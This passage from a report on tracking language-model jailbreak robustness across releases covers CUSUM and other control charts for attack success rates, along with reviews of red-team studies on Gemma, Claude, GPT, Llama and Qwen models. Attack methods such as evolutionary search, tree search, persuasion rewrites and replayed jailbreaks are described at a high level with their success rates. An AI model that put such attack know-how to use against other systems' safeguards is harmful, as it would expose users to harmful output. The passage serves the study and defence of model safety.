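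If attempts are independent, a false alarm occurs only about once in seven years. If the true ASR rises to 8%, the alarm takes 5.6 weeks on average to trigger, and if it rises to 6%, more than a year. Lowering the limit to 18 successes shortens these delays to about 3 and 18 weeks, respectively, but produces a false alarm every 83 weeks on average. A jump to 20% would almost certainly trigger the alarm in the first week under either limit.

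A Shewhart chart works well for detecting a sudden, large fall in robustness. To catch smaller changes, testers need to combine evidence from several weeks. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, introduces methods for doing this.

The exponentially weighted moving average gives recent results more weight than old ones. If x is this week's ASR and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the new average is

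new average = λ × x + (1 − λ) × old average

With λ = 0.2, a single week at 10% raises an average of 5% to only 6%. The average also varies less than the weekly results, so its limits can be narrower. Here the upper limit settles at about 6.5%. If the weekly ASR rose to exactly 8% and stayed there, the average would rise to 5.6%, 6.1%, 6.5% and then 6.8%, passing the limit in the fourth week. A smaller λ gives older results more weight, which helps detect slow declines but delays the response to sudden ones. With λ = 1, the method is a Shewhart chart.

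The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of a decline and resets to zero whenever the total would fall below zero. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes it as mainly a method for gradual shifts, although it can also outperform a Shewhart chart on sudden ones. It performs about as well as the weighted average. It is particularly convenient for attack tests because testers can update it after every attempt, without first grouping attempts into weeks.

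### The CUSUM for successes and failures

To set up a CUSUM, testers choose the normal success rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that they want to detect. Each attempt then gets a score that depends on how much more likely its result would be at p₁ than at p₀:

- a successful attack scores ln(p₁/p₀)
- a failed attack scores ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)], which is negative.

With a normal ASR of 5% and a feared ASR of 8%, a success scores ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470 and a failure scores ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032. The procedure is:

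1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After each attempt, add 0.470 if the attack succeeded and subtract 0.032 if it failed.
3. If the sum is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches 4.6.

The first few dozen attempts might look like this:

| Attempt | Result | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0 |
| 2 | Success | 0.47 |
| 3 | Failure | 0.44 |
| 4 | Success | 0.91 |
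| 5 to 14 | Ten failures | 0.59 |
| 15 to 34 | Twenty failures | 0 |

One successful attack cancels out about 15 failed ones, so the sum tends to rise if more than about 6.4% of attacks succeed and to fall otherwise. At the normal success rate, the sum keeps returning to zero. Without the reset to zero, a good first year would leave the sum far below zero, and a later decline would have to bring it all the way back up before anyone noticed.

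The threshold of 4.6 is ln(100), so the sum reaches it when the results since some earlier attempt are 100 times as likely at an ASR of 8% as at 5%. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to monitor companies that host open-weight models, but to detect falls in accuracy on ordinary tasks rather than successful attacks.

*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) uses a rescaled version, in which every attempt subtracts a fixed amount k and every success also adds 1. In this example, k is 0.064 and the equivalent threshold is about 9.2. Both versions give alarms at exactly the same attempts.

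### How long until an alarm

*A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) judges a chart by its average run length, the average number of samples before it signals. When nothing has changed, this is the false-alarm interval. After a real change, it measures the detection delay. If h is the threshold, standard approximations give

average delay = (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / D₁

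false-alarm interval = (e^h − h − 1) / D₀

D₁ is the average amount by which one attempt raises the sum at the feared rate, ignoring resets, and D₀ is the average amount by which it lowers the sum at the normal rate. Here D₁ = 0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032, or about 0.0081, and D₀ is about 0.0070. The average delay is therefore about 450 attempts, and false alarms come about 13,500 attempts apart. At 200 attempts a week, the team would on average detect the rise after a little over two weeks and get a false alarm about every 68 weeks.

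These formulas ignore overshoot. A success adds 0.470 at once, so the sum usually passes the threshold by a small amount. With overshoot included, the delay is about 470 attempts and the false-alarm interval is about 16,000.

Even with an average of 68 weeks between false alarms, the chance of one within the first 52 weeks is about a half, because the gaps vary widely. If that is too high, raising the threshold to 5.9 makes false alarms about five years apart and lengthens the average detection delay only to three weeks. Each increase in the threshold multiplies the interval between false alarms but only adds to the delay, so a stricter threshold delays detection only slightly when the decline of concern is large enough to detect quickly.

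Small changes take much longer to detect. The next table keeps the threshold at 4.6 and redesigns the CUSUM for four different feared rates.

| Feared ASR | Added per success | Subtracted per failure | Average delay | False-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.693 | 0.054 | 175 attempts (1 week) | 5,650 attempts (28 weeks) |
| 8% | 0.470 | 0.032 | 450 attempts (2 weeks) | 13,500 attempts (68 weeks) |
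| 7% | 0.336 | 0.021 | 960 attempts (5 weeks) | 27,800 attempts (139 weeks) |
| 6% | 0.182 | 0.011 | 3,640 attempts (18 weeks) | 100,800 attempts (504 weeks) |

For small changes, the delay grows roughly as 1 divided by the square of the change, as He and colleagues show. A change one third as large should take about nine times as long to detect, and in the table the delay for a one-point rise is eight times that for a three-point rise. The delay is longer partly because the threshold for the 6% design is high enough to make false alarms rarer. Lowering it to 2.8 would bring false alarms back to one every 13,500 attempts and cut the delay to about 1,880 attempts, or nine weeks.

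### When the size of the change is unknown

A team rarely knows in advance how large a decline will be, but a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 8% also reacts to other rates. By the same approximations, it takes about 65 attempts to detect a rise to 20% and about 2,250 attempts, or 11 weeks, to detect a rise to 6%. This table compares the CUSUM with the two Shewhart limits.

| Method | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect 6% | Weeks to detect 8% | Weeks to detect 20% |
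|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 20 successes in a week | 375 | 56 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Alarm at 18 successes in a week | 83 | 18 | 3.0 | 1 |
| CUSUM designed for 8% | 68 | 11 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The comparison slightly favours the CUSUM, because it assumes that attempts are spread through the week and that the team checks the sum after each one. The CUSUM's advantage over the lower Shewhart limit is small for the rise to 8% and larger for the rise to 6%. The team could also run two CUSUMs, one designed for a small rise and one for a large rise, but this would cause more false alarms. Charting each category of harm separately would have the same effect. Ten independent charts with 200 attempts a week each would together give a false alarm about every seven weeks.

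A gradual decline is harder to detect, because the rate stays close to normal for some time before it reaches the level the CUSUM was designed for. He et al. report that their detector, which looks for a drop of about 10 points, performs worse relative to other methods when quality declines gradually than when it drops suddenly.

### Ignoring changes that are too small to matter

With enough data, a chart will detect changes that nobody cares about. Heinrichs gives the example of a model whose accuracy slips from 95% to 94.9%, which would hardly justify the cost of retraining or replacing it. He proposes monitoring for relevant deviations instead. The team chooses a margin Δ and raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that

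|current quality − baseline| > Δ

With a baseline ASR of 5% and a Δ of 2 percentage points, a rise to 8% should eventually set off the alarm and a rise to 6% should not.

The method fits a smooth curve to the noisy measurements to estimate the current quality. It raises an alarm if the difference between the curve and the baseline exceeds Δ plus an allowance for noise. This allowance accounts for how many chances noise has to cause a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, and for any tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other. In the simulation with constant quality, one version of the method raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of histories.

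The alarm responds to improvements as well as declines, which is useful because an unexplained improvement may mean that the judge no longer detects successful attacks. The team has to fix the length of the monitoring period in advance, because without an end date the method would have to become less sensitive over time. The theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, but in Heinrichs's simulations the method also worked when quality fell abruptly. He found that CUSUM-based methods were the better choice when any change at all is relevant.

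If the ASR settles at 6%, the CUSUM designed for 8% will usually raise an alarm within months, even though a team with a 2-point margin has already decided to accept that rate. A simple remedy is to design the CUSUM around the edge of the margin, with 7% as the "normal" rate and 10% as the rate to detect. The team would then get fewer unwanted alarms but would take longer to notice a rise to 8%.

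### Confidence sequences

A team that wants to check an up-to-date estimate of the ASR whenever it likes can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however many there are. The team can look after every attempt and stop at any point, even because of what it has seen. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals don't allow this, because each has its own chance of missing the true rate, and a team that looks often enough will see one that does.

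In one simple version, the interval contains every rate p at which the probability of getting exactly s successes in n attempts is greater than 0.05/(n + 1). After 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, this interval runs from 2.8% to 8.0%. The ordinary Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 6.5%, so being able to check the results at any time makes the interval almost twice as wide.

This kind of confidence sequence assumes a constant ASR, so it is better for checking an absolute ceiling than for detecting a change. The team can conclude that a model is above a 5% ceiling once the whole interval lies above 5%. If the true rate is 8% from the start, this takes about 835 attempts. If the rate is 5% for a year and then rises to 8%, the old results dilute the new ones, and it takes about another 3,600 attempts, or 18 weeks, for the whole interval to rise above 5%. A team that uses confidence sequences should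 start a new one with each release and use a CUSUM to detect changes within a release.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that methods of this kind should become part of running deployed models. Each interaction would get a score for a property such as safety or refusal behaviour, and a detector would monitor the scores for lasting changes. Xie also recommends methods that stay valid under repeated checking, because people query models many times and choose which outputs to use. The paper is a short discussion with no experiments, so it supports the general approach but doesn't show how well any particular detector works on language models.

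### Related attempts, uncertain baselines and unreliable judges

The delays and false-alarm intervals above assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. Suppose the team tries 20 requests ten times each, and one of them is easy to break. Ten successes in a row add 4.7 to the sum, enough to raise an alarm from that request alone. Counting each request once, as either broken or unbroken, avoids this problem. The normal rate then has to be the share of requests broken at least once in ten attempts, which will be higher than 5%.

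A fixed anchor set can cause the opposite problem. If most of its requests always break the model or never do, the weekly ASR will vary less than it would with independent attempts, so a chart designed for independent attempts will be less sensitive than it could be. In both cases, the team can measure how much the weekly ASR varies while the model stays the same and set the chart's limits from that.

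A CUSUM can give each attack request its own normal success rate. Hospitals have a similar need because some patients are at greater risk than others. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes software for running a CUSUM on surgical failures that can adjust for each patient's risk. With a similar adjustment, an attack that usually fails would add more to the sum when it succeeds than one that often works. This would also help when the mix of attacks varies from week to week.

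The team also can't know the normal rate exactly. When a CUSUM uses an estimated baseline, its false-alarm interval depends on the baseline sample (*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, 2011). If the team measures 5% in 1,000 attempts but the true rate is 5.7%, about one standard error higher, false alarms will come about every 17 weeks instead of every 68. If the true rate is 4.3%, they will come about every eight years, and the team will be slower to notice a modest rise.

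The baseline should therefore include more measurements than any one later test. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulated baselines of 25, 50 and 100 groups of measurements for a different kind of CUSUM. It recommends at least 100 groups if the false-alarm interval must be guaranteed. Collecting that many would take about two years at one group a week, so a team testing a model should run a large batch before monitoring starts, ideally spread over several days.

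A chart also can't correct for a judge that misses the decline. In one simulation by He and colleagues, a provider's quality fell after it had passed its entry tests, and the judge marked 90% of its wrong answers as right. Their system then sent 37% of queries to providers below the required standard. Scoring the entry tests and 5% of later answers against known answers reduced that share to 7%. For attack tests, the equivalent is to have people label a small random sample of replies every week, including replies that the judge counted as failed attacks.

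### Series of only a few releases

A CUSUM works well when there are thousands of attempts in sequence, but someone comparing releases may have only four or five numbers. A straight line fitted to so few points can leave even the direction of the trend uncertain. Suppose four releases have ASRs of 5%, 7%, 6% and 8%. The fitted line rises by 0.8 percentage points per release, but the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from −1.0 to 2.6, so the data are consistent with both a steady improvement in robustness and a rapid decline.

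The order of the results is also weak evidence of a decline. If three releases are equally robust, there is a one in six chance that each will score worse than the one before. A straight line may not fit the results, since a developer can weaken a model in one release and repair it in the next. If testers ran each release only three times, as in the Gemma study, they can only roughly estimate how much each score would vary on a rerun.

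With only a few releases, it is better to compare two of them directly on the same requests, using enough requests to detect the smallest change that matters. Extra attempts make the estimate for each release more precise, but they don't add releases, so they can't show whether a trend will continue.

### What to do after an alarm

*Chapter 4 Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, from the same quality-control textbook, recommends recording what people know about a process in an Out of Control Action Plan for responding when the chart signals. Writing this plan in advance is especially useful for a model, because the people investigating an alarm may be under pressure to explain it away. For severe harms, the plan can call for protective steps before anyone has confirmed the decline. Possible responses listed by Xie include human review, a fallback and suspending a particular feature.

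The investigation should start by repeating the test, using only new attempts and a sample size fixed in advance. The attempts that set off the alarm overstate the ASR, because the sum reaches its threshold just after an unusual run of successes. For example, if the alarm comes 100 attempts after the sum was last at zero, at least 16 of those attempts must have succeeded, so the apparent ASR would be at least 16% even if the true rate were 8%. If the new test shows no decline, the team can reset the sum to zero and continue monitoring, but it should keep a record of the alarm.

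If the rise is still there, the next step is to run the old version on the same day with the same attacks. If its ASR has risen by the same amount, the test is probably the cause. When a provider has changed a model silently, the old version may no longer exist. A team can prepare by including a locally stored open-weight model in every weekly test. That model's weights can't change, so a rise in its ASR would suggest that the attacks, judge or settings had changed.

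The judge and settings need checking even if the old version of the model looks normal, because a fault may affect only the new one. In one team's early run, a strong model seemed to have become much worse because the team had set the limit on reply length too low, which cut off the model's reasoning before it reached an answer. Reading a few dozen replies would reveal a fault like this. Scoring stored replies again shows whether the judge has changed.

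The last time the CUSUM was at zero is also a rough estimate of when the decline began, though it may be off by a week or more when the change is small. The team can compare this date with its log of software updates, system prompt edits and provider announcements.

Results by category and by attack family are worth examining only after a retest confirms the overall rise in attack success. A category may stand out by chance, so it needs its own retest. If the rise comes from one attack family, a targeted repair may be enough, whereas a rise across all of them points to a broader change in the model or its filters.

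After a confirmed decline, the team has to decide which baseline to use from then on. The textbook's advice for setting up a chart is to remove out-of-limit results and recalculate the limits only if someone has found the cause and can prevent it from recurring. For a model that has become weaker, it is safer to keep the old baseline until the developer has repaired the model, because recalculating the normal rate from recent weeks would stop the alarm without making the model more robust.

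## What studies of successive releases have found

Newer models are not always harder to attack than the ones they replace. Researchers who tested several releases from one model family have found both improvements and reversals, often at the same time for different kinds of harm. Their studies have common weaknesses, such as too few runs, attacks that changed between releases, and judges that nobody had checked against enough human labels.

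### A reversal in Gemma's third generation

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, by Subhadip Mitra of Rota Labs, compares four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, released between 2024 and 2026. The models have 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. Mitra ran them from their published weights, so no provider could change them during the tests, and set the temperature to 0.

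The attacks came from an evolutionary search. The program kept a grid with one cell for each combination of attack strategy, text encoding and category of harm, and stored the best attack found so far for each cell. It altered or combined stored attacks and tried the results on the model. A judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scored every reply, and a new attack replaced the stored one if its reply scored higher. The search ran for 200 rounds of 50 attacks.

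The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stored attacks that drew a reply the judge labelled harmful and not a refusal. It therefore measures the share of combinations for which the search found a working attack, not how often an average attempt succeeds. The search starts over on each model, so the attacks are adapted to each generation. Mitra ran the search three times per model, and the table gives averages over those runs, except for the plain requests, which Mitra sent once without any search.

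| ASR | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

All three runs on Gemma 3 gave a higher ASR than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few to produce a statistically significant result. A permutation test calculates how often such a clean separation would arise if the model made no difference to the results. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups completely, one with Gemma 3 on top and one with it at the bottom. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

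The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, which this design can't produce. A bug in the code had left out some rearrangements that should have counted. The revised version, dated November 2026, corrects this and doesn't claim significance. The lowest possible p-value would have been 0.029 (2/70) with four runs per model and 0.008 with five.

Results on plain requests provide some further support. Mitra sent the same 400 requests to each model, and the ASR was 5.2% on Gemma 2 and 11.3% on Gemma 3. If the requests are independent, that gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, these requests were not attacks, and the result depends on the same judge.

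ASR moved in opposite directions in different categories. Between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the cybercrime ASR fell from the highest of any category to almost zero, while the misinformation ASR stayed above 50%. From the first generation to the fourth, the overall ASR fell by about 9 percentage points, but the misinformation ASR rose by about 45. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, because each category has only 36 cells and the copyright ASR on Gemma 4 was 2.8% in two runs and 69.4% in the third. The rise in misinformation on Gemma 3 and the fall in cybercrime on Gemma 4 are far larger than the differences between runs on those models.

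An evaluation of Gemma 4 alone would have shown that misinformation was its weakest category, but not that Gemma 1 resisted those attacks much better despite having a higher ASR overall. An evaluation of Gemma 3 alone would have given a figure of 33.7% without showing that the previous generation had done better.

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 became less robust because it was the first generation to accept images, which required large changes to its architecture. Gemma 4 also accepts images and has the lowest ASR of the four, so accepting images doesn't inevitably make a model less robust. A change in the training data or safety training could also explain the result, as could greater capability, which can help a model follow a disguised request. Only Google has the training details that might settle this.

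The judge is the weakest part of the study. When a larger Llama model reviewed 52 high-scoring replies, it agreed with 34 of the 46 that the first judge had labelled harmful, and with only 5 of 10 in the copyright category. The search probably makes such errors more common, because it keeps the highest-scoring attacks and so tends to collect replies that the judge overrates.

Changing the success criterion changed the figures considerably but not the order of the models. The first version used a looser standard that counted all non-refusals, which gave the four generations rates of 59.4%, 45.5%, 68.7% and 33.9%, about two to three times the rates for harmful replies. Gemma 3 was the weakest and Gemma 4 the strongest under both criteria.

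### Old attacks on new models

Mitra also took the attacks stored for each generation and replayed them on the other three. The replayed attacks drew a harmful reply 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the models they were developed for. Replayed attacks succeeded 4.5% to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4, whichever generation they came from.

These results show how badly a fixed set of attacks can mislead. If a tester had collected attacks on Gemma 1 and tracked robustness with those alone, the ASR would have started at 21.3%, dropped to between 4.5% and 6.7% on Gemma 3, and dropped again on Gemma 4. The tester would have reported a large improvement in the generation that was easiest to attack with a fresh search. On Gemma 3, the replayed attacks even succeeded less often than plain requests. The two sets contain different mixes of requests, but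 a disguise that helps an attack on one model may well hinder it on another.

The first version of the paper made transfer look much higher, again because it counted non-refusals as successes. Between 44% and 46% of replayed attacks avoided a refusal on Gemma 3, and 49% to 52% did so on Gemma 1, but most of those replies were harmless. Counting non-refusals overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, far more than it overstated the success of fresh attacks, so old attacks looked much more durable than they were.

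Some old attacks can still work even when the transfer rate is low. Each archive holds more than 200 attacks, so a 5% success rate leaves ten or more that work on a model they were never designed for. In another model family, FAR.AI found that a jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro still worked unchanged on the new model. Testing DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone could have revealed the same weakness, but not that it had survived from the previous release. This matters because an attacker who already had the jailbreak could have used it with no new work.

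### Three Claude models

The earlier example of a regression, a rise from 2.72% to 8.19% at a point release, comes from tests of Anthropic's models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

Franco ran two kinds of attack at full scale on all three models. In the tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt, drops those that seem to be failing and develops the others. In the persuasion attack, it rewrites the request only once, adding a reason why the target model should help. Each target model faced 15,652 attempts. The table gives the results first for all attempts, then for only those that got a reply.

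| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among replies, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| ASR among replies, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

There were too many attempts for chance to explain the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but differences in how Franco tested the two models might. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both faced the same attacker in the same round of tests. But those models belong to different product lines, and the next model in the Opus line was Opus 5.

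### The five judges

Franco scored the attacks in two stages. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during each attack. Five language models from five companies then judged every flagged reply, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of them classified the reply as harmful. Franco used the same five judges for all three Claude models.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges. It confirmed only 20% of the attempts it reviewed, while the others each confirmed between 58% and 67%. Most attempts could therefore count only if the other four judges all agreed.

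Franco kept every vote, so it is possible to see how the results change under other rules:

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, so the regression from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 doesn't depend on how many votes it takes to count an attack as successful. Opus 4.8 has a higher ASR than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but a lower one if the rule requires three or more.

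The panel can remove the fast scorer's false alarms, but it can't recover successes that the scorer missed. The scorer for the tree search changed between rounds, from Qwen3.7 Max for Fable 5 to the attacker model itself for Fable 5.1. The panel confirmed 59.9% of the flagged tree-search attempts on Fable 5 and 93.8% of those on Fable 5.1, possibly because the new scorer flagged only the clearest cases. If so, it probably missed more of the borderline ones, and the true rate for Fable 5.1 under tree search is above 8.75%.

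Nobody has checked the panel's verdicts against human labels on a large scale. Franco read a small sample of the attacks on Fable 5.1 that the panel unanimously judged successful, and found that about a fifth of the replies began with something like a refusal before giving the attacker what they wanted. A judge that looked only at the opening of a reply would have counted these as failed attacks.

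### How often the models replied

Fable 5 returned an empty reply to almost half of the attempts, and every empty reply counted as a failed attack.

More frequent replies explain about 2.0 of the 3.7 percentage points by which the ASR rose under tree search. Fable 5 replied to about 52% of those attempts and Fable 5.1 to about 72%. If Fable 5 had replied as often as Fable 5.1, and the same share of its replies had been harmful, its ASR would have been about 7.1% instead of 5.0%. By the same calculation, more frequent replies explain only about 0.1 of the 7.2-point rise under persuasion. Nearly all of that rise came from a larger share of the replies being harmful.

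Franco concludes that the persuasion result is a real regression and that the tree-search result is mostly an effect of the reply rate. But some of the missing replies may be due to a safety filter, which is a real defence. A filter is also likely to block the most dangerous attempts first, so the attempts that received replies may not be comparable across models. The rate over all attempts better measures a customer's exposure, though the rate among replies helps explain why that exposure changed.

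### The changed attacker

The most serious problem is that Franco used different attacker models in the two rounds. Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. Both attackers lacked the safety training that would have made them refuse. Fable 5.1 may therefore have scored worse partly because its attacker was better.

Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. The first is that a better attacker should raise the ASR about equally for both kinds of attack, whereas the gap was 16-fold for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search among attempts that drew a reply. The study's tables don't support these figures. They show tree-search rates of 9.74% and 12.07% among replies, and overall persuasion rates that differ by a factor of 18.

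The assumption behind the argument is also doubtful. A persuasion attack gets one try, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacker writes. Tree search gives a weaker attacker feedback and more tries, which may let it catch up. A better attacker could therefore produce the pattern Franco found. But persuasion also separated Opus 4.8 from Fable 5 much more sharply than tree search did, and both models faced the same attacker.

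The second reason is stronger. Under tree search, the ASR for child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. But this shows only that Fable 5.1's improvement in that category outweighed any advantage the new attacker had. The attacker could still have inflated the ASR in other categories.

The third reason is that the two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same family. This is weak evidence, because a newer model can be considerably more capable than an older one of the same size.

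The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to their attack experiments gives a rough idea of how much a better attacker could explain. Suppose the old attacker would score 60% on the MMLU-Pro test. With their median value for the effect of capability, a new attacker that scored 68% could raise the tree-search ASR from 5.02% to 8.75% with no change in the target. The new attacker would have to score about 89% to raise the persuasion ASR from 0.42% to 7.63%. These estimates are only rough because the curve comes from other attack methods with up to 25 attempts. On these estimates, the new attacker could account for the whole tree-search gap but probably not for most of the persuasion gap.

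Fable 5.1 probably resists persuasion less well than Fable 5, but nobody knows precisely how much less. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5, as in the crossed design described earlier, would settle this, but Franco had not done so when the study came out.

An evaluation of Fable 5.1 alone would have shown that the model withstood more than nine attempts in ten, but it would have missed the changes within categories. Persuasion attacks on requests about criminal and economic harm succeeded 15.7% of the time, up from 0.5% on Fable 5, while child safety improved under tree search. A developer who saw only the rise in the overall ASR might have undone a change that had improved child safety.

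### GPT, Llama and Qwen

Liu and colleagues tested far more models, though most are now outdated. The 33 versions came from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The latest GPT model was the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and the latest Qwen models were from the Qwen3 generation of 2025.

The main strength of the study is that every version faced three kinds of test:

- In the misclassification tests, small changes to the instructions or the text tried to make the model choose the wrong label.
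- In the jailbreak tests, three automated methods tried to get answers to forbidden questions, and GPT-4 judged the replies.
- In the hallucination tests, the model had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one that another model had written.

The three snapshots of GPT-3.5 show why one kind of test is not enough. The November 2023 snapshot resisted jailbreaks best, but without worked examples in the prompt it had the lowest accuracy on all five classification tasks, both with and without an attack. It was also the most easily misled in two of the three hallucination tasks. The January 2024 snapshot recovered much of the lost accuracy but resisted jailbreaks less well. A team that ran only classification tests would have recorded a decline followed by an improvement, the reverse of what the jailbreak tests showed.

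GPT-4 followed a similar course. Its June 2023 snapshot rejected only 53.7% of forbidden questions even when they were plainly worded. The January 2024 snapshot was the most resistant to all three jailbreak methods. The April 2024 snapshot was the weakest of the four against one of the methods, had the lowest accuracy on most of the classification tasks and did significantly worse than the January snapshot in the hallucination tests. Customers who requested GPT-4 without specifying a date still received the June 2023 snapshot, so many may not have benefited from the better jailbreak resistance of later ones.

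GPT-4o became more resistant to jailbreaks in its latest snapshot, but its accuracy on one classification task under attack fell from 88.9% to 88.1% and then to 83.0% over the three snapshots. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI concentrated on jailbreaks because they had become a prominent concern by 2024.

To test whether safety training could cause such a trade-off, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The trained model resisted all three jailbreak methods better but did worse on three classification tasks. This shows that the trade-off can occur in one small model and makes it more plausible that something similar happened to GPT-3.5, but it is not direct evidence about OpenAI's training, which remains secret.

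The Qwen results vary with model size. Among the smallest models, newer versions resisted jailbreaks better. Among models with about 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 rejected the largest share of plainly worded forbidden questions but resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier versions, so a developer that tested it only with plain questions would have seen only the improvement.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because the researchers compared base models with versions trained for conversation. A base model is trained to continue text, not to refuse requests, yet nearly all the Llama versions appeared to reject almost every plainly worded forbidden question. The base models probably often produced rambling or irrelevant text, which the judge counted as harmless. If so, a later version that answers questions more competently could look less robust than a base model with no safeguards.

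A similar problem affects the classification results. The researchers allowed each model to produce only one token, but the Llama tokenizer splits one of the required labels into five tokens. Some Llama models seemed to understand the question but did not give the label in the expected form. Changes in their scores may therefore reflect how well each version's output fits the answer format, as well as how well the version resists attack.

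### Weekly tests that located a model switch

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week, through the general model names that many customers use. They could not afford to run every attack each week, so they ran only the misclassification tests.

GPT-3.5's results changed abruptly between 12 and 19 February. With no worked examples in the prompts, accuracy both with and without attacks fell on three of the five tasks and rose on a fourth. On the fifth, accuracy improved under attack but hardly changed on ordinary inputs. GPT-4's results were stable throughout.

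According to OpenAI's release notes, the cause was that OpenAI switched the name gpt-3.5-turbo to the January 2024 snapshot on 16 February. The weekly tests had dated the change to within a week using only the model's answers. An average over the five tasks would have shown the change less clearly, because the gains would have offset some of the losses.

The change must have happened in February 2024, although Liu and colleagues date it to February 2023 in both the preprint and the journal version. In both versions they also write that the weekly tests began in the fourth week of 2024, and a footnote gives 16 February 2024 as the date of the switch. The snapshot that OpenAI replaced that day did not exist until June 2023.

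A single evaluation in late January 2024 would have tested a model that customers stopped receiving under that name about three weeks later. The weekly tests detected the switch, but they don't show whether jailbreak resistance changed at the same time. To find out, the researchers would have needed to include at least a small set of jailbreaks in the tests each week.

### Why one study found steadier improvement

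Huang and colleagues, who built the JailMeter judge, tried 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attack success rate generally fell in newer models, most clearly within the same family. They interpret this as a sign that safety training has improved.

The attacks probably explain much of the contrast with the other studies. Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini to develop prompts for the methods that needed a model. They made one set of 660 attack prompts and appear to have sent it to all 12 models. The newer models therefore faced attacks fitted to older or smaller models. On Gemma, attacks reused in this way succeeded much less often than new ones, and they would have suggested an improvement where a search for new attacks found a decline.

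The falling ASR may still reflect real progress against well-known attacks. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encodings and split-up text, on two of the Claude models. The panel confirmed success rates of 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5, in almost 47,000 attempts on each. Developers seem to have largely blocked this kind of attack, at least in these models. An evaluation that relied on such attacks would have almost no room to detect further improvement, and could miss a regression like the one under persuasion.

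The judge is a less convincing explanation. Huang and colleagues required a complete answer, which should lower their rates for old and new models alike. The order of the Gemma generations stayed the same under two very different criteria, and Fable 5 did better than Fable 5.1 however many votes a success required.

A judge could still distort the trend if it made different mistakes on different models. For these tests, Huang and colleagues used a small model that they had trained to imitate JailMeter, using replies from Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini. It agreed with human labels on 95.15% of the replies in their benchmark, all of which came from GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on newer models is less certain, and if it missed successful attacks on them, the ASR would appear to fall.

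Huang and colleagues tested no Gemma or Claude models, so their results can't contradict the reversals in those families. Their findings partly agree with those of Liu and colleagues for the families both groups tested, since GPT-4o also became more resistant to jailbreaks in its later snapshots. The findings disagree most clearly on Llama, where Liu and colleagues found that one of the smaller Llama 3 models was weaker than its predecessors against two of three jailbreak methods. Comparisons of base and conversational models may explain some of that disagreement.

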